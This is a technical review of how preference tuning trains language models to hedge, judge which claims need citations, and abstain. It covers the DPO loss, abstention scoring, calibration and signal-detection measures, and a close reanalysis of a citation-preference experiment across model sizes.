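# Preference tuning of hedging, sourcing and abstaining in language models, and how the gains vary with model size

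## Epistemic habits and how preference tuning trains them

An epistemic habit is a recurring way a language model handles what it knows and does not know. Hedging means using words or a number to tell the reader how sure the model is of a claim. Sourcing means judging which claims need a citation and attaching one that supports each of them. Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer, either because the model does not know it or because the question has none. Developers can train each habit separately, often by preference tuning, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The gains can vary considerably with model size, measured by the number of adjustable parameters (3B means three billion).

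In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave two Qwen2.5 models the same training in saying "I don't know". They tested both on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents to read. The score was the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so an abstention counted as zero. The 3B model gained 22.2 points, rising from −0.3 to 21.9, while the 32B model gained 10.9, rising from 29.1 to 40.0. Gains did not consistently shrink as models got larger, since the biggest in the same comparison, 31.9 points, went to an 8B model from another family. Still, the Qwen results raise the questions of whether such narrow training helps small models more, and whether it gives them an ability or brings out one they already had.

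### From pretraining to preferences

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters, runs the model over an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Most of a model's knowledge of the world comes from pretraining, but pretraining does not reliably teach it to answer questions the way a user wants.

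Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of example responses. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the example response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline. SFT raises the probability of that text, token by token, but has no way of marking a response as bad. A preference pair adds a second, worse response to the same prompt (here, roughly, tell the professor you were busy) and records which of the two somebody preferred.

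The older way of using such pairs has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, until it scores preferred responses above rejected ones. They then run online reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses during training, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. For factual questions, the reward can instead come from a checker that compares the response with a known answer, so no preference data is needed.

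Wei and colleagues used a checker of that kind with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the mean is −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the mean is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. The effect on abstention therefore depends on how often the model gets that question right.

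Online training can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2B model that almost never abstained on mathematics problems, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward. They added a round of SFT beforehand so that the model would sometimes abstain.

### The three habits as preference pairs

The table gives invented pairs for each habit, some of them built on questions from the literature.

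| Habit | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | What is the capital of Tanzania? | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Dar es Salaam." | "I'm certain it's Dar es Salaam." |
| Sourcing | Which sentence needs a citation more? (A) The drug halves the risk of stroke. (B) Some visitors found the building impressive. | "A" | "B" |
| Abstaining, question has no answer as posed | How much Prednisone should a dog get at 5 mg per kg? | "That depends on her weight. How much does she weigh?" | "Give her 50 mg." |
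| Abstaining, model lacks the answer | A question the model gets wrong | "I don't know." | The model's own wrong answer |
| Answering, model has the answer | A question the model gets right | The right answer | "I don't know." |

Both answers in the hedging row are wrong (the capital is Dodoma), and the pair trains a model only in how to word a doubtful claim. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, sort such wording into weakeners, which express uncertainty, and strengtheners, which express certainty. An answer with neither is a plain statement. They also found that the human raters who labeled existing preference data were biased against expressions of uncertainty, so a developer who wants a model to hedge probably has to build pairs for that purpose.

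On sourcing, Ando and Harada (2026) asked people which of two Wikipedia sentences should carry a citation (*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*). Training on these pairs can teach a model which sentences need a source, but not whether a source supports the claim it is attached to.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from directly answering as abstaining, including one that says "I don't know", voices uncertainty or points out what the question leaves out. No amount of knowledge would let someone answer its dog question without the dog's weight, or answer a question that rests on a false premise. Other questions have answers that a given model doesn't know, and a larger model will usually know more of them.

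With that second kind, "the same training" can mean different examples for different models. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes the scheme in the table's last two rows, in which "I don't know" is the chosen response for questions the model can't answer and the rejected one for questions it can. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the model answered them correctly before tuning. Wei and colleagues used a much stricter rule for their SFT baselines, treating a question as outside a model's knowledge only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Under any of these rules, a small model ends up with more "I don't know" examples than a large one, even when both start from the same questions.

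### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs and skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it with this loss, which training minimizes on average over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\bigr), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

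Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response (w for "win") and y_l the rejected one (l for "lose"). The model in training is π_θ, with parameters θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model, usually taken after SFT. Δ_w and Δ_l therefore measure how much training has changed the log-probabilities of y_w and y_l. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.

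The formula is derived from the older two-step method. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the penalized reinforcement learning problem. In that solution, a response's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves the expression inside σ, so the model serves as its own reward model.

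Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logs are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2, the response becomes about 7.4 times as likely. If it also lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 1, that response falls to about 37% of its former probability. With β = 0.1, the value Ando and Harada used, the margin inside σ is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss falls to about 0.554.

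With β = 0.5 the same shift would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20, so a higher β means a smaller departure from the reference is enough to reach the same loss. Each pair's gradient is also weighted by how badly the model still orders the pair. In the original example, this weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.43, and it keeps shrinking as the margin grows.

The loss depends only on the difference, though. If the chosen response lost 1 and the rejected one lost 4, the margin would still be 0.3, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the chosen response has become more likely.

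In the abstention pairs, "I don't know" is the preferred response to some questions and the rejected response to others. Unless it memorizes the pairs, a model can get a low loss on both kinds only if its internal processing distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Without such a signal, training can do little more than change how often the model abstains overall.

### LoRA adapters

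Many of these experiments leave most of the model unchanged and train a small add-on. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only those two. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to the original when training begins. After training, the developer can add BA into W so that the model runs no slower than before.

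A square matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 (the rank Ando and Harada chose) has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Using the same adapter rank at every model size complicates comparisons, because it trains a smaller fraction of the larger model. For a square matrix, the adapter's share is 2r divided by the width, where r is the rank, so rank 16 amounts to 1.6% of a matrix 2,048 wide and 0.4% of one 8,192 wide. Whether this difference matters for habits this narrow is an empirical question.

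### Measures

The main measure for sourcing is the agreement rate, the share of sentence pairs in which the model picks the same sentence as the human. Choosing at random gives 50%.

Measuring abstention requires both recall and precision. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. If 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model abstains on 30 questions, 24 of them unanswerable, its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. Recall alone can mislead because a model can raise it by abstaining more often, even on answerable questions. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, preference tuning raised one 3B model's correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.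 Papers also define recall differently. Jha and colleagues use "abstention recall" for abstentions divided by abstentions plus wrong answers, a formula that gives 100% to a model that never answers.

The truthfulness score, also used in the Qwen comparison, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can rise even when a model gives fewer right answers. Based on the published figures, the 3B model's initial score of −0.3 came from 45.1% right and 45.4% wrong answers. After training, it had 38.1% right and 16.2% wrong, so its score rose by 22 points while its share of right answers fell by 7. A model that always abstains scores zero, which can be a big improvement on a hard benchmark.

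Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which both *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) set out. It sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin B_m by the number of answers in it:

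$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 55% of them right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points. It could reduce this error to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 64%, its overall accuracy, but then the confidence scores wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Detecting this problem requires a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

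### Why size might matter

Small models gain more, perhaps because they lack the habit before tuning. In Ando and Harada's experiment, a 1B model judged what needs a citation no better than chance before tuning, and larger models did better. If tuning supplies the missing habit, models that start out better should gain less.

The opposite prediction follows if tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which a model learns its knowledge and core abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes good responses more probable without adding much knowledge or ability. If larger models have more self-knowledge, meaning a better internal signal of which answers they have right, tuning has more to bring out and they should gain more. Jha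 and colleagues lean towards this view because their 4B model held up better than their 2B model when rewards favoured abstaining, though the two models came from different families.

The difference may instead come from how the gains are calculated. Ando and Harada report relative changes, which favour whichever model starts lowest. A rise from 50% to 55% is a relative gain of 10%, while the same 5 points added to 60% is a relative gain of 8.3%. The models also differ in headroom, the most a model could gain by making better use of what it already knows. On the truthfulness score, this is the gain from replacing every wrong answer with an abstention, which would have been 45.4 points for the 3B Qwen model and 27.1 for the 32B. The small model gained 22.2 points, or 49% of its headroom, and the large one gained 10.9 points, or 40%, so the gap between them is much narrower as a share of headroom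 than in points.

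## What theory predicts about model size and gain

How much a model can gain from learning to abstain depends on how many of its answers it should withhold and how well it can identify them. Smaller models usually have more answers to withhold, but they may be worse at identifying them. A simple scoring rule shows how these two effects trade off.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is a penalty of zero or more. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only when

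$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% with λ = 1 and 90% with λ = 9. With λ = 0 it is zero, so any guess does at least as well as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that most popular benchmarks use λ = 0, and proposed stating a threshold t in the prompt along with the matching penalty, t/(1 − t). Developers can also build the penalty into training. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL used λ = 1, while Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties.

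The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its own p accurately. Models may also ignore the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should produce more abstentions. The models barely responded to the threshold even when they were given the probability that their answer was right. A high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model bases its decision to abstain on its chance of being right.

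### Headroom

With λ = 1, a model that always answers scores the average of 2p − 1 over all questions. Where p is below one half, 2p − 1 is negative, and abstaining raises it to zero, a gain of 1 − 2p. A model that abstains on exactly those questions gains its full headroom, which for n questions is

$$\text{headroom} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\;p_i<1/2}(1-2p_i)$$

Lowering p on any question raises this sum or leaves it unchanged. So if a large model is at least as likely as a small one to be right on every question, its headroom can't be bigger. But models with the same average accuracy can have different headroom. At 50% accuracy, a model with p = 0.5 on every question has none, while one with p = 0.1 on half the questions and 0.9 on the rest has a headroom of 0.40.

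This example uses two hypothetical models with illustrative numbers. The small model has p = 0.1 on 60% of questions (weak) and p = 0.9 on the other 40% (strong). The large model has the same two values of p, but only 30% of its questions are weak. Each weak question adds 0.8 to the sum, so the headrooms are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the small model and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the large one. If they always answer, the models score −0.16 and 0.32. Perfect abstention would raise these scores to 0.32 and 0.56, so the small model would match the untuned large one.

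The earlier calculation for the Qwen models used a more generous bound, setting headroom equal to the share of wrong answers. That bound assumes a model can distinguish its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, and would give headroom of 0.58 and 0.34 here. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses a bound of the same kind for classifiers that may decline to answer. It attributes the shortfall from that bound to several causes, including noise in the questions and ranking error, which means accepting likely mistakes ahead of likely successes. Better abstention can reduce ranking error but not the noise.

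### Imperfect discrimination

Real models miss some weak questions and drop some strong ones. Let w be the share of questions that are weak, h the share of weak questions on which the tuned model abstains, and f the share of strong questions on which it abstains. In the example, dropping a weak question gains 0.8 and dropping a strong one loses 0.8, so

$$\text{gain} = 0.8\,\bigl[\,wh-(1-w)f\,\bigr]$$

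If the small model abstains on 30% of its weak questions and 10% of its strong ones, it gains 0.8 × (0.18 − 0.04) = 0.112. If the large model abstains on 90% of its weak questions and 5% of its strong ones, it gains 0.8 × (0.27 − 0.035) = 0.188. The large model now gains more despite having half the headroom, because it uses 78% of its headroom, compared with 23% for the small model.

Giving both models the same abstention rates restores the original order:

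| Model | Gain if it abstains on 30% of weak and 10% of strong questions | Gain if it abstains on 90% of weak and 5% of strong questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small (60% weak) | 0.112 | 0.416 |
| Large (30% weak) | 0.016 | 0.188 |

The formula also covers a model that abstains at random, for which h and f are equal. If each model abstained on a random tenth of all questions, the small one would gain 0.016 and the large one would lose 0.032. So a study could find that abstention training helps small models more even if no model had learned anything about which answers to trust.

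### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory separates how readily a model abstains from how well it chooses when to. It assumes that each question produces some internal evidence that the model's answer is wrong, and that the model abstains when this evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. On weak questions the evidence follows one bell curve, and on strong questions it follows another of the same width, centred lower. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which in the notation above are

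$$d' = z(h)-z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(h)+z(f)\bigr]$$

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means the model is reluctant to abstain. The small model in the example has d′ = 0.76 and c = 0.90, and the large one has d′ = 2.93 and c = 0.18.

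The small model did poorly partly because of its threshold. At the best threshold for its d′ of 0.76, it would abstain on 82% of weak questions and 56% of strong ones, for a gain of 0.213. The large model's best gain at its own d′ is 0.189, so the small model would be ahead again. But the small model would then answer only 28% of all questions, which few users would want.

Moving the threshold counts as elicitation because the model applies a different cut-off to information it already had. A rise in d′ could mean that training gave the model new information about which of its answers are wrong, which would be a new ability. It could also mean that training connected the model's replies to an internal signal it already had, which would still be elicitation. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to measure what the model represented before tuning.

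The same distinction applies to hedging, because calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot point out that rescaling confidence scores without changing their order does not change which questions the model answers at a given answer rate.

Dong and colleagues showed that training can move the criterion almost without changing discrimination. They asked models whether a tool was a wise choice in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. In each of four models of 8B to 24B, they added a direction to the internal activations that made the model readier to say yes, then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the modified model. The criterion moved in all four copies with no significant change in discrimination, although a modest change remains possible in two of them. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by one to five points. Training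 on the correct answers instead changed both the criterion and discrimination and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the better discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks.

The benefit of shifting the criterion depends on the model's starting criterion. On other benchmarks, the copies generally became more accurate where the original model had been too reluctant to act, and their accuracy fell or barely changed where the original had been too ready to act. The criterion can also shift between model releases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that d′ hardly changed between two generations of DeepSeek models (1.27 and 1.32), while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more reluctant to abstain.

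The separation between criterion and d′ is only approximate in language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulations meant to shift only the criterion also changed d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. A small rise in d′ after tuning is therefore not strong evidence of a new ability.

### Floors, ceilings and relative gains

The choice of measure can create a size effect or hide one. Suppose three models choose between two options, as in tests of which sentence needs a citation, and tuning improves their discrimination by the same amount, a shift of 0.5 on the z scale:

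| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 | 38% | 38% |
| 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 | 11% | 58% |
| 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 | 2% | 73% |

The weakest model appears to have gained the most both in points and in relative terms, but the strongest model had the largest share of its errors removed. All three measures describe the same improvement, so a claim that small models gain more needs to hold on more than one of them.

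A starting score at chance also doesn't show how much a model might gain from tuning. A model that always picks the first of two options scores 50% when the answers are balanced, and so does a model that can't make the judgment at all. The first might improve sharply after light tuning because it only has to stop favouring a position, whereas the second would have to learn the judgment.

At the other end, a model can make too few errors for a study to measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-5.5 on 108 questions and could not compute this measure because the model got every question right.

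The size of a gain also depends on the scoring scale, so raw gains from studies with different scoring rules are not comparable. Moon describes two ways of scoring answers at a threshold t, both of which give 1 for a right answer. The first gives 0 for abstaining and deducts t/(1 − t) for an error, and the second gives t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Both favour the same decisions, but a difference on the second scale is (1 − t) times as large as on the first. At t = 0.9, a gain of 0.5 on the first scale is 0.05 on the second.

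### What the same pairs teach different models

Models tuned on the same preference data may not learn the same thing from it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference tuning can improve a model by using the difference in quality between two responses, even if the model could already write a better response than either. They tuned two Llama models on pairs written by weaker models. The 3B model's average benchmark score rose by 1.2 points to 59.0, and the 8B model's by 0.6 to 64.5. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made both models worse.

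Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple two-class model. They measure the skill of the student (the model being tuned) by α₀, which is 0 at chance and 1 when the student is perfect. The teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels have skills α_c and α_r. The guaranteed improvement in α₀ grows with the square of

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \text{noise}$$

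where the noise term reflects teacher errors that reinforce the student's own. A wider gap between the teachers helps, and a stronger student gains less. Ignoring noise, the factor 1 − α₀² is 0.75 for a student with α₀ = 0.5 (67% accuracy) and 0.19 for one with α₀ = 0.9 (86%). Squaring makes the guarantee about 16 times larger for the weaker student. The two Llama results point the same way, but two models are thin evidence, and a guaranteed minimum in logistic regression is not a forecast for a language model.

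Across the 21 datasets that Geng and colleagues used to tune one 8B model, performance rose with the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the 8B model to prefer a 72B model's responses over those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse. The researchers suspect this happened because both responses were much better than the 8B model's own, so that making the rejected one less likely suppressed good behaviour.

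Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, distinguish the gap between the models that write the responses from the gap between the two responses in each pair. They trained an 8B model on mathematics pairs, always taking the rejected response from a 3B model and taking the chosen one from increasingly strong models. Science and coding scores kept rising, but mathematics scores barely changed. They attribute the flat mathematics scores to the 8B model already being good at mathematics, which would be a ceiling effect, but they tuned only one model and so couldn't check whether a weaker one would have gained more.

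The correctness of the chosen answer also mattered less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues found that even pairs that ranked a wrong answer above a right one slightly improved mathematics scores, so a model can learn something quite different from what a pair's label suggests. Geng and colleagues trained a 3B model to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two, and the average number of headings it wrote rose from 5.9 to 81.1. Similarly, training a model to always prefer the more hedged response could plausibly make it hedge everything.

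Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for shortcuts of this kind. If a feature appears independently in a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones, a model using only that feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. With hedges in 90% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones, the accuracy is 90%, and reaching it requires no information about which claims are doubtful. For student models of about 1B to 8B, Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two fixed models worked worse than pairs from a varied pool, which they attribute to such differences in style. One 1B model gained 4.8 points from varied pairs and lost 0.1 on average from fixed ones.

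Abstention data can contain a shortcut that differs with model size. If a developer built abstention pairs from each hypothetical model's own right and wrong answers, "I don't know" would be the chosen response in 58% of the small model's pairs and 34% of the large model's, so the easiest thing to learn would be to abstain more for the small model and to answer more for the large one.

There is also evidence that larger models can learn more from the same pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted one preference dataset from easy to hard and tuned Qwen2.5 models on growing portions of it. The 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs and the 14B model with the easiest 81%. Adding harder pairs made both models' results worse.

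The DPO loss may partly explain why gains vary with model size. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) showed that DPO struggles to correct pairs that the starting model ranks the wrong way round. If a model begins by giving the rejected response 55 times the probability of the chosen one, the difference in log-probability is about 4. With β = 0.1, training can cut the loss on that pair from 0.693 to 0.513 before the model makes the two responses equally likely. A small model that starts with more such pairs may therefore learn less from them, even though it has more to correct.

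### How discrimination grows with size

Theory can't predict how fast discrimination improves as models get larger. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, measured it for Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions. AUROC was near chance at 1.5B and 0.78 at 7B, then stayed between about 0.73 and 0.83 up to 72B, except for 0.67 for the 72B model on one dataset.

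In the worked example, under the same bell-curve assumptions, the small model's AUROC is about 0.66 and the large one's is about 0.86. In Hu's results, AUROC rises by about that much between 1.5B and 7B, but there is no similar jump between 7B and 72B. If this pattern is general, a 7B model could gain more than a 1.5B one because it discriminates better, while above 7B, smaller models should gain more because larger ones have less room to improve.

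Other measurements don't consistently show a plateau. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports a rise from 0.77 for a 4B model to 0.84 for a 120B model from another family. In the tool-use experiments, Dong and colleagues found that discrimination rose with size within most families but peaked at 9B in one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found no simple relation with parameter count and cautions that it tested too few sizes to establish a trend.

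*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) explains that a newer model's AUROC can rise because the model is less confident in the errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered its predecessor's score. Gemma 4 correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that its predecessor had got confidently wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence on the errors that persisted fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Fixing errors reduces headroom, whereas lower confidence in the remaining errors lets a model use more of the headroom it has, so the same rise in AUROC could lead to a smaller or a larger gain from abstention training.

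These measurements can also depend on how answers are scored. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first reported that more accurate models used their knowledge less efficiently when judging their own answers, but the relation disappeared after Cacioli corrected a length bias in the automatic scoring. Even a reliable curve for untuned models would not show how much tuning improves discrimination at each size, which only training experiments can measure.

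## An experiment that tunes judgments about what needs a citation

Ando and Harada trained models in only one part of sourcing, judging which claims need a citation. They tuned five models of very different sizes on the same human choices and concluded that DPO brought "especially large benefits for smaller models". Their smallest model did improve the most in relative terms, but one of the two largest gained about as much in percentage points.

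### The sentences and the judges

The sentences come from *WikiSQE* (2023), a collection of 3.4 million Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged with 153 kinds of label, such as "dubious" or "clarification needed". Ando and Harada chose 19 of these labels and grouped them into eight categories: missing information, errors copied from a source (marked "sic"), doubtful claims, vague wording, a biased point of view, medical content, jargon and unclear writing. They drew 750 sentences from each category and made 3,000 pairs, each with sentences from two different categories. There were about 107 pairs for each of the 28 combinations of categories.

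One of 402 participants judged each pair, choosing the sentence that needed a citation more. Every batch contained two repeated pairs, and the researchers kept a batch only if the participant answered the repeats consistently. They then removed 404 pairs in which at least one item wasn't a proper sentence, which left 2,596.

People most clearly wanted citations for medical sentences, choosing them 76% of the time over vague ones and 66% of the time over unclear ones. Many other combinations were close to even, such as the 50.5% to 49.5% split between sentences with missing information and sentences with copied errors. Based on the published preferences, a model that had learned only to pick the medical sentence when a pair contained one, and guessed on the rest, would agree with people on about 63% of the pairs with a medical sentence and 53% of all pairs.

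### How untuned models compared with people

Before any tuning, Ando and Harada tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Llama 1B agreed with people on 50.0% of pairs, the same as guessing. Llama 3B reached 56.3% and Llama 70B 61.6%, so agreement rose with size within that family. DeepSeek scored highest, at 62.7%, followed by Qwen Max (62.4%), Llama 70B, Claude Sonnet 4 (61.5%) and GPT-5 (61.2%). With 2,596 pairs, each rate has a standard error of about one point, so the order of the top five means little.

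The stronger models also chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did. People chose them 58.7% of the time, Llama 70B 74.8% and DeepSeek 73.5%. Llama 70B's rate is 16 percentage points above people's, or 27.4% higher in the relative terms the researchers use. They attribute the gap to training data, since Wikipedia text is full of such labels. The count includes sentences marked "medical citation needed", so part of the gap may just be a stronger preference for medical claims. Whether the gap is a mistake is also debatable, because the models agreed with Wikipedia's editors more often than the paid judges did.

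Sentences with numbers showed the opposite pattern. People chose them 61.9% of the time, and every model chose them less often, from 48.0% for Mistral Small to 61.6% for GPT-5. Models also chose too few sentences that named a person. Llama 70B chose them 41.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people. On both person names and "citation needed" labels, Llama 70B was further from the human rate than Llama 1B, which had almost no preferences to correct, even though Llama 70B agreed with people more often overall.

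### The DPO run

Ando and Harada used 1,206 pairs for training, 100 for validation and 1,288 for testing. They trained LoRA adapters for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training pairs) and kept the epoch that did best on the validation pairs. They list one set of hyperparameters, including a learning rate of 0.00002, and no adjustments for model size. If the eight GPUs split each batch in the usual way, each update used 64 pairs, and the full 20 epochs took fewer than 400 updates.

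They report the results as relative changes in agreement. The table converts these to approximate percentage points, and its last column gives the share of the model's disagreements with people that tuning removed.

| Model | Untuned agreement | Relative change | Tuned agreement (approx.) | Gain in points | Disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50.0% | +11.8% | 55.9% | +5.9 | 12% |
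| Llama 3B | 56.3% | +9.1% | 61.4% | +5.1 | 12% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | −1.6% | 60.6% | −1.0 | −3% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | −0.2% | 57.2% | −0.1 | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | +9.7% | 65.4% | +5.8 | 14% |

The conversion is rough because the untuned rates come from the whole dataset and the tuned rates come from only the test half. An untuned model's rate on the test half would typically differ from its overall rate by about a point, which could shift the tuned rates in the table by a similar amount. The gains would barely change if the researchers compared each model before and after tuning on the same test pairs, since 11.8% of one point is about 0.1.

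Llama 1B and Mistral Large gained almost the same amount. Llama 1B's relative gain was larger only because it started lower, and tuning removed a larger share of Mistral Large's disagreements. After tuning, Mistral Large scored above all 11 untuned models, while Llama 3B scored about the same as the untuned Llama 70B.

Llama 1B seems to have learned more than a preference for medical sentences. The published change for that category implies a score of about 59% on pairs with a medical sentence. Combined with the overall score, that implies about 55% on the other pairs, up from chance.

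Ando and Harada also conclude that tuning weakened the influence of Wikipedia's labels. They don't report how often the tuned models chose "citation needed" sentences, so there is no direct evidence for this. Agreement fell furthest for Llama 70B, which overselected those sentences the most.

### Did the smaller models gain more?

An agreement rate measured on 1,288 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points:

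$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1288}} \approx 0.014$$

A gain is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is about 2.0 points if the two errors are independent. The true error may be a little lower because both rates probably come from the same pairs. The gains of 5.1 to 5.9 points are too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs, but the small drops for Llama 70B and Mistral Small could easily be noise.

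The difference between two models' gains is less certain than either gain alone, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. Llama 1B gained 6.9 points more than Llama 70B, or about 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that tuning helped the smaller Llama more. But Mistral Large gained 5.9 points more than Mistral Small, about 2.1 standard errors in the other direction. Llama 1B, Llama 3B and Mistral Small gained 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the two large models. The difference of 1.2 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.8.

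So the claim about smaller models holds within the Llama family but not the Mistral family. Five models are too few to establish a general relation with size, especially since Ando and Harada name the Mistral models without giving their parameter counts.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Even the Llama result may not be due to model size itself. Llama 1B started at chance, possibly because it failed to express a judgment it already had. The researchers suggest that position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option is in a particular position, probably contributed to its poor start. In an appendix they dismiss the problem because the position of the human choice varied, but the bias can still hide what the model can do when the position varies.

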